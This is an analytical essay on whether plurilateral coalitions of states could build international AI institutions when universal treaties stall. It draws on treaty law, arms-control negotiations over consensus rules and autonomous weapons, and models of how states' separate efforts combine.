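# Plurilateral coalitions as a route to international AI institutions when universal treaties stall

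## What a plurilateral coalition is, and the argument for starting with one

A plurilateral coalition is a group of some, but not all, states that makes rules together or founds a common institution. The rules may or may not be legally binding. Governments have used such coalitions in trade since the 1970s, and researchers and policy institutes now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI). The alternative is a universal treaty, negotiated by all states and meant to bind them all. A universal treaty on AI would have to satisfy both the United States and China, which hold most of the computing power behind the most capable models and are competing to build better ones. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, judge that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is close to impossible for now. A coalition would let willing states begin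 and admit others later.

Since Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at Davos in January 2026, much of the discussion has been about "middle powers", states with diplomatic or economic weight but without the computing power of the United States or China. Two months after the speech, Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital-rights organisation, asked what a coalition of such states would mean in practice for AI. Treaty law is part of the answer, because it limits what a small coalition can impose on states outside it.

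### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It may be called a convention, protocol, charter or something else, and the name normally makes no legal difference. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making treaties, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains the stages in plainer terms.

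States negotiate a treaty's text and then adopt it, which settles the text's form and content. Adoption generally requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the text, but at an international conference two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States then sign the treaty. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed does not yet have to carry out its terms. It must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The state agrees to be legally bound when it ratifies the treaty. The time between signature and ratification allows its government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.

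Even then the treaty may bind nobody. It must first enter into force, and if the text sets no rule for this, all the negotiating states have to consent to be bound. Drafters of large treaties commonly avoid that default by requiring only a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require ratification by certain kinds of state. States that come later join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Accession is possible only if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiators agreed to it, or if all the parties agree afterwards. The founders therefore control who can join. They can open the treaty to every state in advance, or they can leave out an accession clause and keep a veto over each newcomer.

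These stages can take years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a technical text, was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

The most important rule for a small coalition is Article 34, under which a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Under neighbouring articles, an outsider takes on a duty only if the parties intend it and the outsider accepts it expressly in writing. Rights are easier to give, because an outsider's consent is presumed unless it indicates otherwise. Article 38 recognises that a treaty rule can also come to bind outsiders more slowly, as customary international law, the body of rules that grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it.

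Suppose twenty states agree by treaty to ban a dangerous kind of AI training. The treaty does not bind a twenty-first state that continues that training, but the twenty can refuse to sell it chips, as far as their other treaties allow, or offer it benefits for joining. A universal treaty has the same weakness, since it also binds only the states that consent to it.

### What counts as a plurilateral coalition

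Dimitropoulos, Chen and Chaisse (2025) give two definitions of a plurilateral agreement in *Plurilateralism*. In international law, the term usually means an agreement with more than two parties but without the wide membership of a multilateral treaty. Their own, narrower definition covers only binding agreements on a particular sector that some members of an international organisation, or of a broader agreement, make within that framework.

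The narrow sense of "plurilateral" comes from trade. The founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) distinguishes multilateral agreements, which bind all members, from plurilateral ones, which bind only the members that have accepted them. Adding a plurilateral agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires the consensus of all members, and India and South Africa have opposed recent attempts, including an investment agreement with more than 120 participants. Some groups have avoided this requirement. The 29 signatories of the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, for example, wrote their tariff cuts into their existing WTO commitments and extended them to every member. The agreement took effect once its participants accounted for over 90 per cent of world trade in the products concerned.

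AI has no equivalent of the WTO that a smaller agreement could be part of, so the numerical definition is more useful here. It also includes groups with non-binding rules, which Dimitropoulos and colleagues exclude.

A coalition's treaty and a universal treaty go through the same legal stages. They differ in which states negotiate the text and which states the drafters hope to bind. Small numbers bring one legal advantage, which is that they can limit reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. If few states negotiated the treaty, and each consented on the condition that all would apply the whole of it, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. A member of an AI testing agreement on those terms could not exempt its own military laboratories unless all the other members agreed.

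Regional bodies such as the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) also have limited membership, but their members come from one part of the world and they deal with many subjects. A plurilateral coalition forms around a particular subject, and its members can come from different continents. A military "coalition of the willing", such as the US-led force that invaded Iraq in 2003, is a temporary partnership for one operation and need not leave behind any rules or organisation for others to join.

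The line between a coalition and a declaration is less clear, because a declaration is a kind of text and a coalition may issue one. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to create binding obligations, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. A government that ignores such a text breaks no treaty. But some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong. Whether an AI declaration is binding therefore depends on what its signatories intended, not on its title alone.

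### What an AI institution might do

An international AI institution could assess the science of AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It could also set standards, test AI models by common methods, verify that states and companies comply with agreed limits, or share the benefits of AI with countries that lack access to it. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *International AI Institutions* includes emergency response and joint research among its seven institutional models, and counts forty-nine proposals for new bodies. It uses "institution" broadly, for anything from a formal organisation with a founding document to an informal group such as the G7.

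These tasks do not all need the same members. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the rest. On that view, some tasks warrant the broad membership of the United Nations (UN), while others may be feasible only among a few countries that share aims, have the relevant AI capabilities or can move faster. A coalition could then take on one task without replacing the UN in the others.

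### The argument in five premises

The case for starting with a coalition rests on five premises:

1. Waiting for every state takes too long or weakens the result.
2. A smaller group can achieve enough of the purpose.
3. The group will hold together.
4. The group can draw outsiders in or restrain them.
5. Starting small does not cause more harm than it prevents.

The premises depend on one another. A group of middle powers has a much greater need to influence outsiders than a group that already contains every state that matters. The founders cannot simply add members until the group is big enough, because each new member brings its own objections to the text.

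Premise 1 is about both speed and quality. The Carnegie Endowment expected in 2024 that negotiating and ratifying legal conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that because the UN tends to decide by consensus, it risks agreeing only on the lowest common denominator. Critics have already said this of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds that the UN track has produced few concrete results, and that the main initiatives have grown inside restricted groups that remain open to interested non-members.

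Someone could accept all of this and still not want a coalition. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may come only after an AI crisis, and they advise governments to have draft treaties ready for one. They attribute the deadlock largely to rivalry between the United States and China. If they are right, a small group that included both countries would probably face the same deadlock. Premise 1 is false if a treaty open to every state could enter into force in time, with terms strong enough for the risks it addresses.

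How small a group can be under premise 2 depends on its purpose. A few dozen governments could pay for a respectable scientific assessment, but a limit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depends mainly on the United States and China, because the companies that build those models are overwhelmingly there. A coalition's critical participants are the states without which it cannot achieve its purpose. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticizes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that democracies coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access. It objects that the dangers he describes, including biological weapons, do not stop at the coalition's borders. This objection is strongest against a coalition meant to prevent catastrophe and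 much weaker against one that sets standards for its own markets. Premise 2 is false if a critical participant stays outside the coalition.

Premise 3 is false if members do better by leaving than by staying, and treaty law gives it only modest support. Parties must perform a treaty in good faith, but they may leave on whatever terms it allows, and the United States has recently withdrawn from climate accords and the World Health Organization. Members may also be tempted to benefit from others' efforts without contributing. The Information Technology Agreement extended its tariff cuts to non-signatories without requiring anything in return, and Dimitropoulos and colleagues report that the United States and the European Union are increasingly reluctant to support such deals. They add that this worry applies more to market access than to cooperation on regulation, which is mildly encouraging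 for shared AI standards, though perhaps not for an agreement that asks members to hold back their own companies.

The argument needs premise 4 because, under Article 34, a coalition cannot impose rules on outsiders, so it has to make them want to join or make staying out disadvantageous. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests forming coalitions on practical problems such as deepfake detection and the watermarking of AI output, with standards that others could later adopt. It offers the European Union's AI Act as a good example. Yet Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the same institute five months earlier, found that the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of other countries to follow European rules, had not yet appeared in AI. Many likely imitators had turned elsewhere. The later paper shows that other countries could copy a standard, which is weaker evidence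 than a record of them doing so. Premise 4 is false if the states that matter neither join nor change their conduct, whatever the coalition offers or withholds.

Some of the harms relevant to premise 5 fall on states that had no say. Dimitropoulos and colleagues record the concern that developing countries will tend to have no part in designing the rules and may lack the capacity to comply if they join later. According to the Carnegie Endowment, having many overlapping bodies also gives dissatisfied states more room to seek a friendlier forum or set up a rival one, and strategic adversaries are especially likely to do so.

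Some scholars cited by Dimitropoulos and colleagues argue that a small group can be the best option, not just a fallback. Under common rules, each country gives up the rules it would have chosen for itself, and when preferences differ widely, that loss can exceed the gain from including everyone. This reasoning was developed for trade regulation, where a country outside the agreement mostly misses out on a benefit, but it applies less well to AI risks that cross borders. Premise 5 is false if the coalition leaves the world worse off than if its founders had waited, by provoking a rival bloc or weakening the universal effort.

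## How consensus rules stall treaties, and what waiting costs

The first premise of the case for a coalition is that waiting for every state to agree takes too long or weakens the result. Much of the evidence comes from arms control, where states usually negotiate by consensus.

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes unless a participant formally objects, whereas a unanimity rule requires every participant to vote for it. States that are absent, undecided or mildly opposed can therefore let a proposal pass under consensus by staying silent, but their missing votes would defeat it under unanimity. A state that does object under consensus has to do so in front of the others, which may harm its diplomatic relations.

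Chairs have sometimes interpreted consensus loosely. At the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared the final text adopted over Bolivia's objection, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. Chairs in arms control rarely try this, so a determined objector there can block a decision whether the rule is consensus or unanimity.

### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being overruled

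In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it can act. They imagined a person who chooses the rule before knowing which decisions will come up. She faces external costs, the harm she can expect from decisions others make against her wishes. These fall as the required number rises and reach zero at unanimity, because she can then block anything that hurts her. She also faces decision costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement. These grow with the required number, and steeply near unanimity, when each remaining member knows the group cannot act without him and can ask for something in return.

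The best decision rule requires agreement from k members, where k minimizes the sum of the external cost, E(k), and the decision cost, D(k). A group should therefore require wide agreement where a bad decision could ruin a member, and less where little is at stake. Buchanan and Tullock include useful bargains that are never made in the decision costs, and thought these costs could be too high to justify requiring unanimity in a large group.

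Their reasoning helps explain why governments insist on consensus in arms control, where a bad decision could endanger a state's security. But a state that loses a vote at a treaty conference can decline to ratify the treaty and so remain unbound, whereas a citizen whose side loses a vote must still obey the law. The state may still face pressure to comply, but it loses much less than the citizen does. Treaty conferences should therefore be able to manage with less than unanimity, and the Vienna Convention's default of two-thirds is consistent with this.

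In the model, the whole group carries out whatever it decides, so the model does not cover a drawback of letting states stay out. A state that loses the vote at a treaty conference can decline to join, and it may be the one whose weapons or AI systems the others wanted to limit.

The political scientist Douglas Rae later objected that unanimity favours members who are content with the status quo, because they can preserve it by vetoing every proposal. In AI negotiations, unanimity would favour states whose companies are ahead and would rather not have limits.

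### How the odds fall with numbers

Full agreement can quickly become unlikely as a group grows. If each of n states accepts a text with probability p, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them accept is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that chance is about 90 per cent for ten states and about 14 per cent for the UN's 193 members.

| Number of states | Each accepts with probability 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
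|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 65 (Conference on Disarmament) | 4% | 52% | 94% |
| 128 (Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons) | 0.1% | 28% | 88% |
| 193 (United Nations) | 0.005% | 14% | 82% |

If all 193 states must agree, each would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of accepting to give the treaty a 90 per cent chance of adoption. If only two-thirds had to agree, and each state had a 75 per cent chance of accepting, the treaty would be adopted more than 99 times in 100.

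Agreement can be easier or harder than the table indicates because states do not decide independently. Many vote in blocs. If the 193 states acted as ten blocs, each with a 99 per cent chance of accepting, the chance of agreement would rise to about 90 per cent. Diplomats can also rewrite a text to satisfy an objector, or offer a concession on another subject, so a first refusal is seldom final.

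However, a veto gives states a reason to hold out. A government that would have accepted the text in a majority vote may refuse it under consensus to win a concession, and once one state has objected, others can join it at less risk. States can also reach agreement by bargaining away the substance of the text, which would count as a success in the calculation.

The assumption that every state is equally likely to accept is probably the most misleading part of the calculation, because opposition tends to come from a few governments with a strong interest in the matter. If nine states in a group of ten each accept with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.1, the chance of full agreement is about 9 per cent, lower than for the 193 states in the first example. A small coalition therefore avoids the problem only by leaving out the likely objectors, and on AI those may be the states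 it most needs.

### Two treaties that escaped a veto

The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. It then worked on a ban on nuclear tests, and has not produced a treaty since 1996. Its consensus rule covers the annual programme of work as well as treaty texts, so one member can prevent talks from even starting. In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme that included negotiations to ban the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. Pakistan, which feared that such a ban would make India's larger stock permanent, then blocked the steps needed to carry out the programme. The consensus rule alone cannot explain the stalemate, since the Conference completed the chemical weapons treaty under the same rule, but its members' interests had since moved further apart.

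In August 1996 India refused to join a consensus in the Conference on the text of the test ban. One of its objections was that the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states with nuclear reactors, including India, have all ratified it. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

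Thirty years later, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify; India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The negotiators chose this strict form of minimum participation clause because nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while a rival remained free to test. In effect, though, they replaced India's veto over the text with 44 vetoes over its entry into force. Even so, the treaty's preparatory commission has built a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions.

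The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for exports of conventional weapons, was easier to bring into force. The General Assembly began the process in December 2006. A first negotiating conference failed in July 2012, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a second on 28 March 2013. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states, and entered into force on 24 December 2014. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020. Russia and India also abstained and have not joined, and the United States signed but has not ratified.

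In both cases supporters kept the text and changed the voting rule, which helps separate the effect of the rule from that of the underlying disagreement. Majority voting produced an adopted text within days or weeks. It could not make the objectors ratify, but that stopped only the treaty that needed their ratification. The two cases also weaken the argument for a coalition somewhat, because they show that states can get around a veto by negotiating a treaty among all states and then putting it to a vote in the General Assembly.

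### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest treaty effort on a use of AI concerns autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty restricts especially harmful weapons through separate protocols, and its parties decide by consensus. In the fifth year of discussion, they could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW*.

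Talks on a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons failed again on 17 December 2021, at the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed major military powers for blocking a majority that wanted a treaty. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, names the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents. The United States had argued that such weapons could have benefits, such as greater precision. Switzerland's disarmament ambassador, Felix Baumann, warned that technology could overtake the talks (Cyprus Mail, 2021).

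In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to ban autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that no action had followed the first appeal and that the two leaders believed the gap between the technology and its regulation had widened.

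By then many governments wanted to set a date. In October 2026 seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, extended the deadline to 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

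The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The day before, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to begin with a dispute over procedure. They thought it would object to the custom of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. Russia did block the agenda on the first day.

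Løvold (2026) followed the text through the rest of the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He supports a treaty and openly criticizes both countries, but his account of the drafting is detailed. A clear majority first backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters then gave way in stages during the night. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, and the draft no longer presumed that it would end up as a protocol. At about two in the morning, the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate"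 had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Only a mandate for a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 remained. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Either the United States or Russia can veto a binding protocol at that point.

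The Swiss government called this a significant step forward. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and campaigners described the result as the lowest common denominator, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The Swiss have a point, since the parties could not agree even on this much in 2021. But it took them five years, and the text has no settled content or legal force.

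The mandate might have passed under a two-thirds vote. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. Two-thirds of the convention's 128 parties is 86, so nearly all of the 98 would have had to be parties and vote in line with their stated positions.

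The two main opponents also objected on substance. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. A majority vote would have launched negotiations without changing either view. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now seek them elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. This case strongly supports premise 1, on both delay and dilution, but it also makes premise 2 harder to satisfy, because the states that caused the delay are among those whose weapons matter most.

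### What three years of negotiation would cost

AI changes faster than most subjects of treaties. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, presented its first report. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Researchers commonly measure this capacity by how long a skilled person would need to do the longest tasks that agents can complete.

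Over a three-year negotiation, the length of tasks that agents can complete would double about five times at the slower rate and nine times at the faster one, a 35-fold to 512-fold increase. Agents that could complete a one-day task when the talks opened would be able to complete tasks of between seven working weeks and two working years when the talks closed. Three years would also be quick compared with the cases above. The Arms Trade Treaty took eight years from the first resolution to entry into force.

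These figures are projected from a trend that could slow, and they measure ability at software work, which is only a loose guide to danger. How much delay matters depends on how much harm the missing rules would have prevented. Delay can also make the eventual agreement harder to reach, because companies and armed forces keep investing in what a treaty would restrict.

A coalition also needs time to negotiate, and it covers less. Suppose a coalition could have rules in place after one year and a universal treaty after three. Suppose also that the harm to be prevented is the same in each of the next ten years. The coalition's rules would be in effect for nine years and the treaty for seven, so the coalition would do as much good as the treaty only if its rules prevented at least seven-ninths, or 78 per cent, of the harm the treaty would prevent each year. That threshold would fall to 39 per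 cent if the treaty had only an even chance of succeeding, and to 22 per cent if the treaty were certain but took eight years.

Rapid AI progress can favour the universal treaty over the coalition. If harm grows every year as AI becomes more capable, most of it falls in the later years, when the treaty would already be in force, so wide coverage matters more than an early start. Speed matters most if an early harm could be irreversible, or if the first rules make later and wider ones easier to agree. Governments can also start a coalition while they continue to negotiate with everyone. They have to choose between the two only if the coalition would use up the effort or goodwill that the universal treaty needs.

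### Reasons to wait

Consensus gives weak states a protection they would lose under majority voting. A small country has one vote among 193 and little influence in private bargaining, but if it has a veto, large states must listen to it. In the cases above, however, the states that used the veto were nuclear powers or governments under sanctions. Small states may also benefit when drafters drop a clause because they expect an objection. Such cases leave few traces, so the record of open vetoes probably understates how much consensus helps small states.

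Defenders of consensus also expect better compliance, since governments are more likely to carry out what they have freely accepted. But the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. A treaty that has lost its prohibitions during negotiations is easy to obey. High compliance would therefore count in favour of consensus only where the treaty also required states to change their conduct.

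Another reason for patience is that early rules may regulate the wrong thing. For example, a treaty might define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, and developers might then learn to build equally capable models with much less. The doubling figure supports this worry as well as the case for haste, because rules written at the start of a three-year period would apply to very different systems by its end. Ten states can amend a mistaken rule more easily than 193, which favours beginning with a few. But the UN panel warned that if states wait until the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

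Agreement might also come quickly after a disaster, as Wilkinson and colleagues suggest for AI. This happened with nuclear power. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which entered into force a month later. The agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before the accident, so the negotiators had a starting point.

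The convention adopted after Chernobyl mainly imposed a modest duty on states to notify others of accidents that might affect them. A treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994. For AI, a plan that relies on a crisis also assumes that the crisis will be severe enough to move governments but mild enough to leave them time to respond. Chernobyl suggests that governments respond faster when an institution and a prepared text already exist, and a coalition could supply both before a crisis.

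Patient negotiation among all states can still produce binding law, even during open hostility between large powers. The best recent evidence is the High Seas Treaty, which allows states to create protected areas in waters outside national jurisdiction. The UN General Assembly set up a working group on the subject in 2004, and formal negotiations began in 2018. The conference adopted the text by consensus on 19 June 2023, although Russia dissociated itself from it. The treaty reached its required 60 ratifications in September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026.

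The High Seas Treaty took more than 21 years to enter into force after its working group was created, and more than seven after formal negotiations began. It differed from the talks on autonomous weapons in two ways. The conference could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote if efforts at general agreement failed, so no state could expect its objection to block the treaty. And any 60 states could bring the treaty into force. A protected area in the ocean is worth having even if some large countries do not recognise it, but a limit on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China.

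## Which states a coalition needs for its purpose

Any 60 states could have brought the High Seas Treaty into force. Some tasks in AI governance likewise don't depend on which states take part, while others fail if one capable state stays outside. Premise 2, that a smaller group can achieve enough of the purpose, may therefore be true for one task and false for another, depending largely on how the efforts of separate states combine.

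### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a shared benefit is the sum of what each member of a group contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. If country i contributes an effort xᵢ, the shared benefit X can follow one of these rules:

- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, so every contribution counts.
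- Best effort: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), so only the largest contribution counts.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), so the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone.

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) discusses global problems of each kind. One country with the right missile could deflect an asteroid and save every other country. Slowing climate change depends on countries' combined cuts in emissions. Eradicating polio depends on the country with the weakest vaccination programme, because the virus can spread again from there.

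Suppose five countries, A to E, can contribute 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units of effort, and a country outside the coalition contributes nothing.

| Rule | Benefit if all join | If A stays out | If E stays out | Benefit needed | Critical participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | 40 | 30 | 40 | 25 | None, as long as A or B joins |
| Total effort | 100 | 60 | 95 | 80 | A and B, who also need C or D |
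| Weakest link | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | All five |

Under the total-effort rule, the coalition reaches only 60 without A and 70 without B, so it needs both. Together they supply 70, and either C or D can supply the rest, but E's contribution is too small. Under the weakest-link rule, E can make the project fail as easily as A can. The benefit to everyone would double if E doubled its effort, but would not change if A did.

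The rule also affects how willing countries are to contribute. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding in laboratory experiments under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-effort rule. So each state is most tempted to leave a task to another state when the task needs the fewest states. A review of *Why Cooperate?* gives the example of satellite navigation, which a country may have good reason to build alone, although its leaders would prefer that another country paid.

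### Who has the computing power

Computing power is the usual measure of what a state could contribute, or threaten, in AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, which are sites with enough specialised chips to train large models. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of their computing power, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent.

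The panel took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), whose data end in March 2025 and cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The shares are based on where the machines are, which is not always where their users are, because companies rent computing power across borders.

Newer estimates of China's share of AI computing power are lower. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate based on customs records. It found that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead, and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and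 computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of the smuggled chips would raise it to roughly 8 per cent.

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a state can build. According to the UN panel, Chinese institutions produced 35 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, about a third, with a much smaller share of the world's chips. One reason is that training leading models uses only part of the total computing power, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. A state with a small share could still build a frontier model by concentrating its chips on one project.

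### Tasks that a few states can do

A method for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon follows the best-effort rule. Once one state has published a good test, others can use it, and a poor test elsewhere does not make it worse. Few states could supply a good test. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

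But there is more than one possible supplier. Tanner and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre had agreements with five leading developers. In July a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods. Neither country is essential for inventing a test if the other, or a group of middle powers, can do it.

Using the test is more demanding. Some methods examine a model's internal workings, and outside evaluators can apply them to a closed model only with access from its developer. Since American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models, a coalition without those two governments would need the companies to grant access voluntarily. A test also serves as a common standard only if many states adopt it. Barrett discusses global standards and single best efforts in separate chapters, and a shared evaluation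 method has features of both.

Safety research is also close to the best-effort rule, because one team's technique for controlling AI agents could serve everyone. Several teams working in parallel improve the odds that one succeeds, so extra members still help. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls such intermediate cases "better-shot".

Lack of computing power need not prevent middle powers from contributing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If a tenth of it is outside the United States and China, the rest of the world hosts the equivalent of 1.7 million, compared with about 200,000 in the largest known AI supercomputer of March 2025. Middle powers could not easily pool all of this, because American cloud companies own part of it and it is spread over many sites,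 but much safety research needs only a small fraction.

The total-effort rule applies to reporting incidents in which an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. Suppose each country has an independent 5 per cent chance of discovering a fault in a widely used model within a month. A coalition of ten countries then has a 40 per cent chance of learning about the fault in that time, compared with 92 per cent for fifty countries and 99 per cent for a hundred. Each new member raises the chance, but by less than the one before, which favours starting with a few.

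A country's share of computing power is a poor guide to whether it should join an incident-reporting scheme, since incidents happen wherever people use AI. The UN panel notes that safeguards may not fit local patterns of use, citing an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A coalition of rich countries might learn of such a scam late. The United States would be the most valuable member, because its companies can see how people around the world use their models. Without the United States, a coalition could still gather reports from its members, and the OECD already maintains an independent database of AI incidents.

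### Preventing a dangerous system

A ban on building a dangerous frontier system comes closest to the weakest-link rule, but it needs to include only the states able to build one. A country without advanced chips has nothing to give up and poses no threat if it stays out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a research institute that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, argues that one reckless project outside an agreement could undo the restraint of all its members. It adds that partial agreements slow cautious states while reckless ones advance rapidly.

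A simple calculation suggests that partial coverage is worth more than this implies. Suppose that five states can build a catastrophically dangerous system, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so in the next decade. The chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. If all five join a coalition whose rules cut each member's chance to 1 per cent, the combined risk falls to 5 per cent. If only four join, it falls to about 14 per cent, so the coalition achieves about three-quarters of the reduction it would with all five.

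The outsider's own chance of building the system may rise if it hires the members' researchers and takes over their markets. That chance would have to rise from 10 to about 39 per cent to cancel the coalition's benefit. The calculation treats the five states as equally dangerous. If the outsider were the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, the coalition would probably leave most of the risk in place.

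A coalition aimed at prevention therefore needs both the United States and China, and those two may not be enough. By the estimate above, the tenth of computing power outside the two countries is about eight times what the largest known supercomputer had in March 2025.

A coalition could do without some of the other capable states if it controlled what they need to buy. The MIRI team notes that American companies design most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and that only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. The UN panel found that a single provider has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several of these steps. A coalition that relied on such controls would have to include Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, even if they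 don't train frontier models.

### A threshold set by share

Founders can name the states they need in the treaty, as the drafters of the nuclear test ban did with 44 states. The Information Technology Agreement set a minimum share of trade instead. Under the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), the tariff cuts would take effect only if participants with approximately 90 per cent of world trade in the products accepted the agreement by 1 April 1997. Wide coverage mattered because the cuts would apply to imports from every WTO member, including those that had not joined.

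The 29 original participants accounted for about 83 per cent of the trade. *ITP pact nets less than 90% 'threshold'* (Raghavan, 1997) reported that talks in January 1997 brought in only a few more. By 26 March, eleven others had joined the original 29, including Malaysia, the sixth-largest exporter. The 40 participants then covered 92.5 per cent of the trade, and the agreement went ahead, according to the WTO's *Elimination of tariffs on computer products by year 2000 agreed* (1997).

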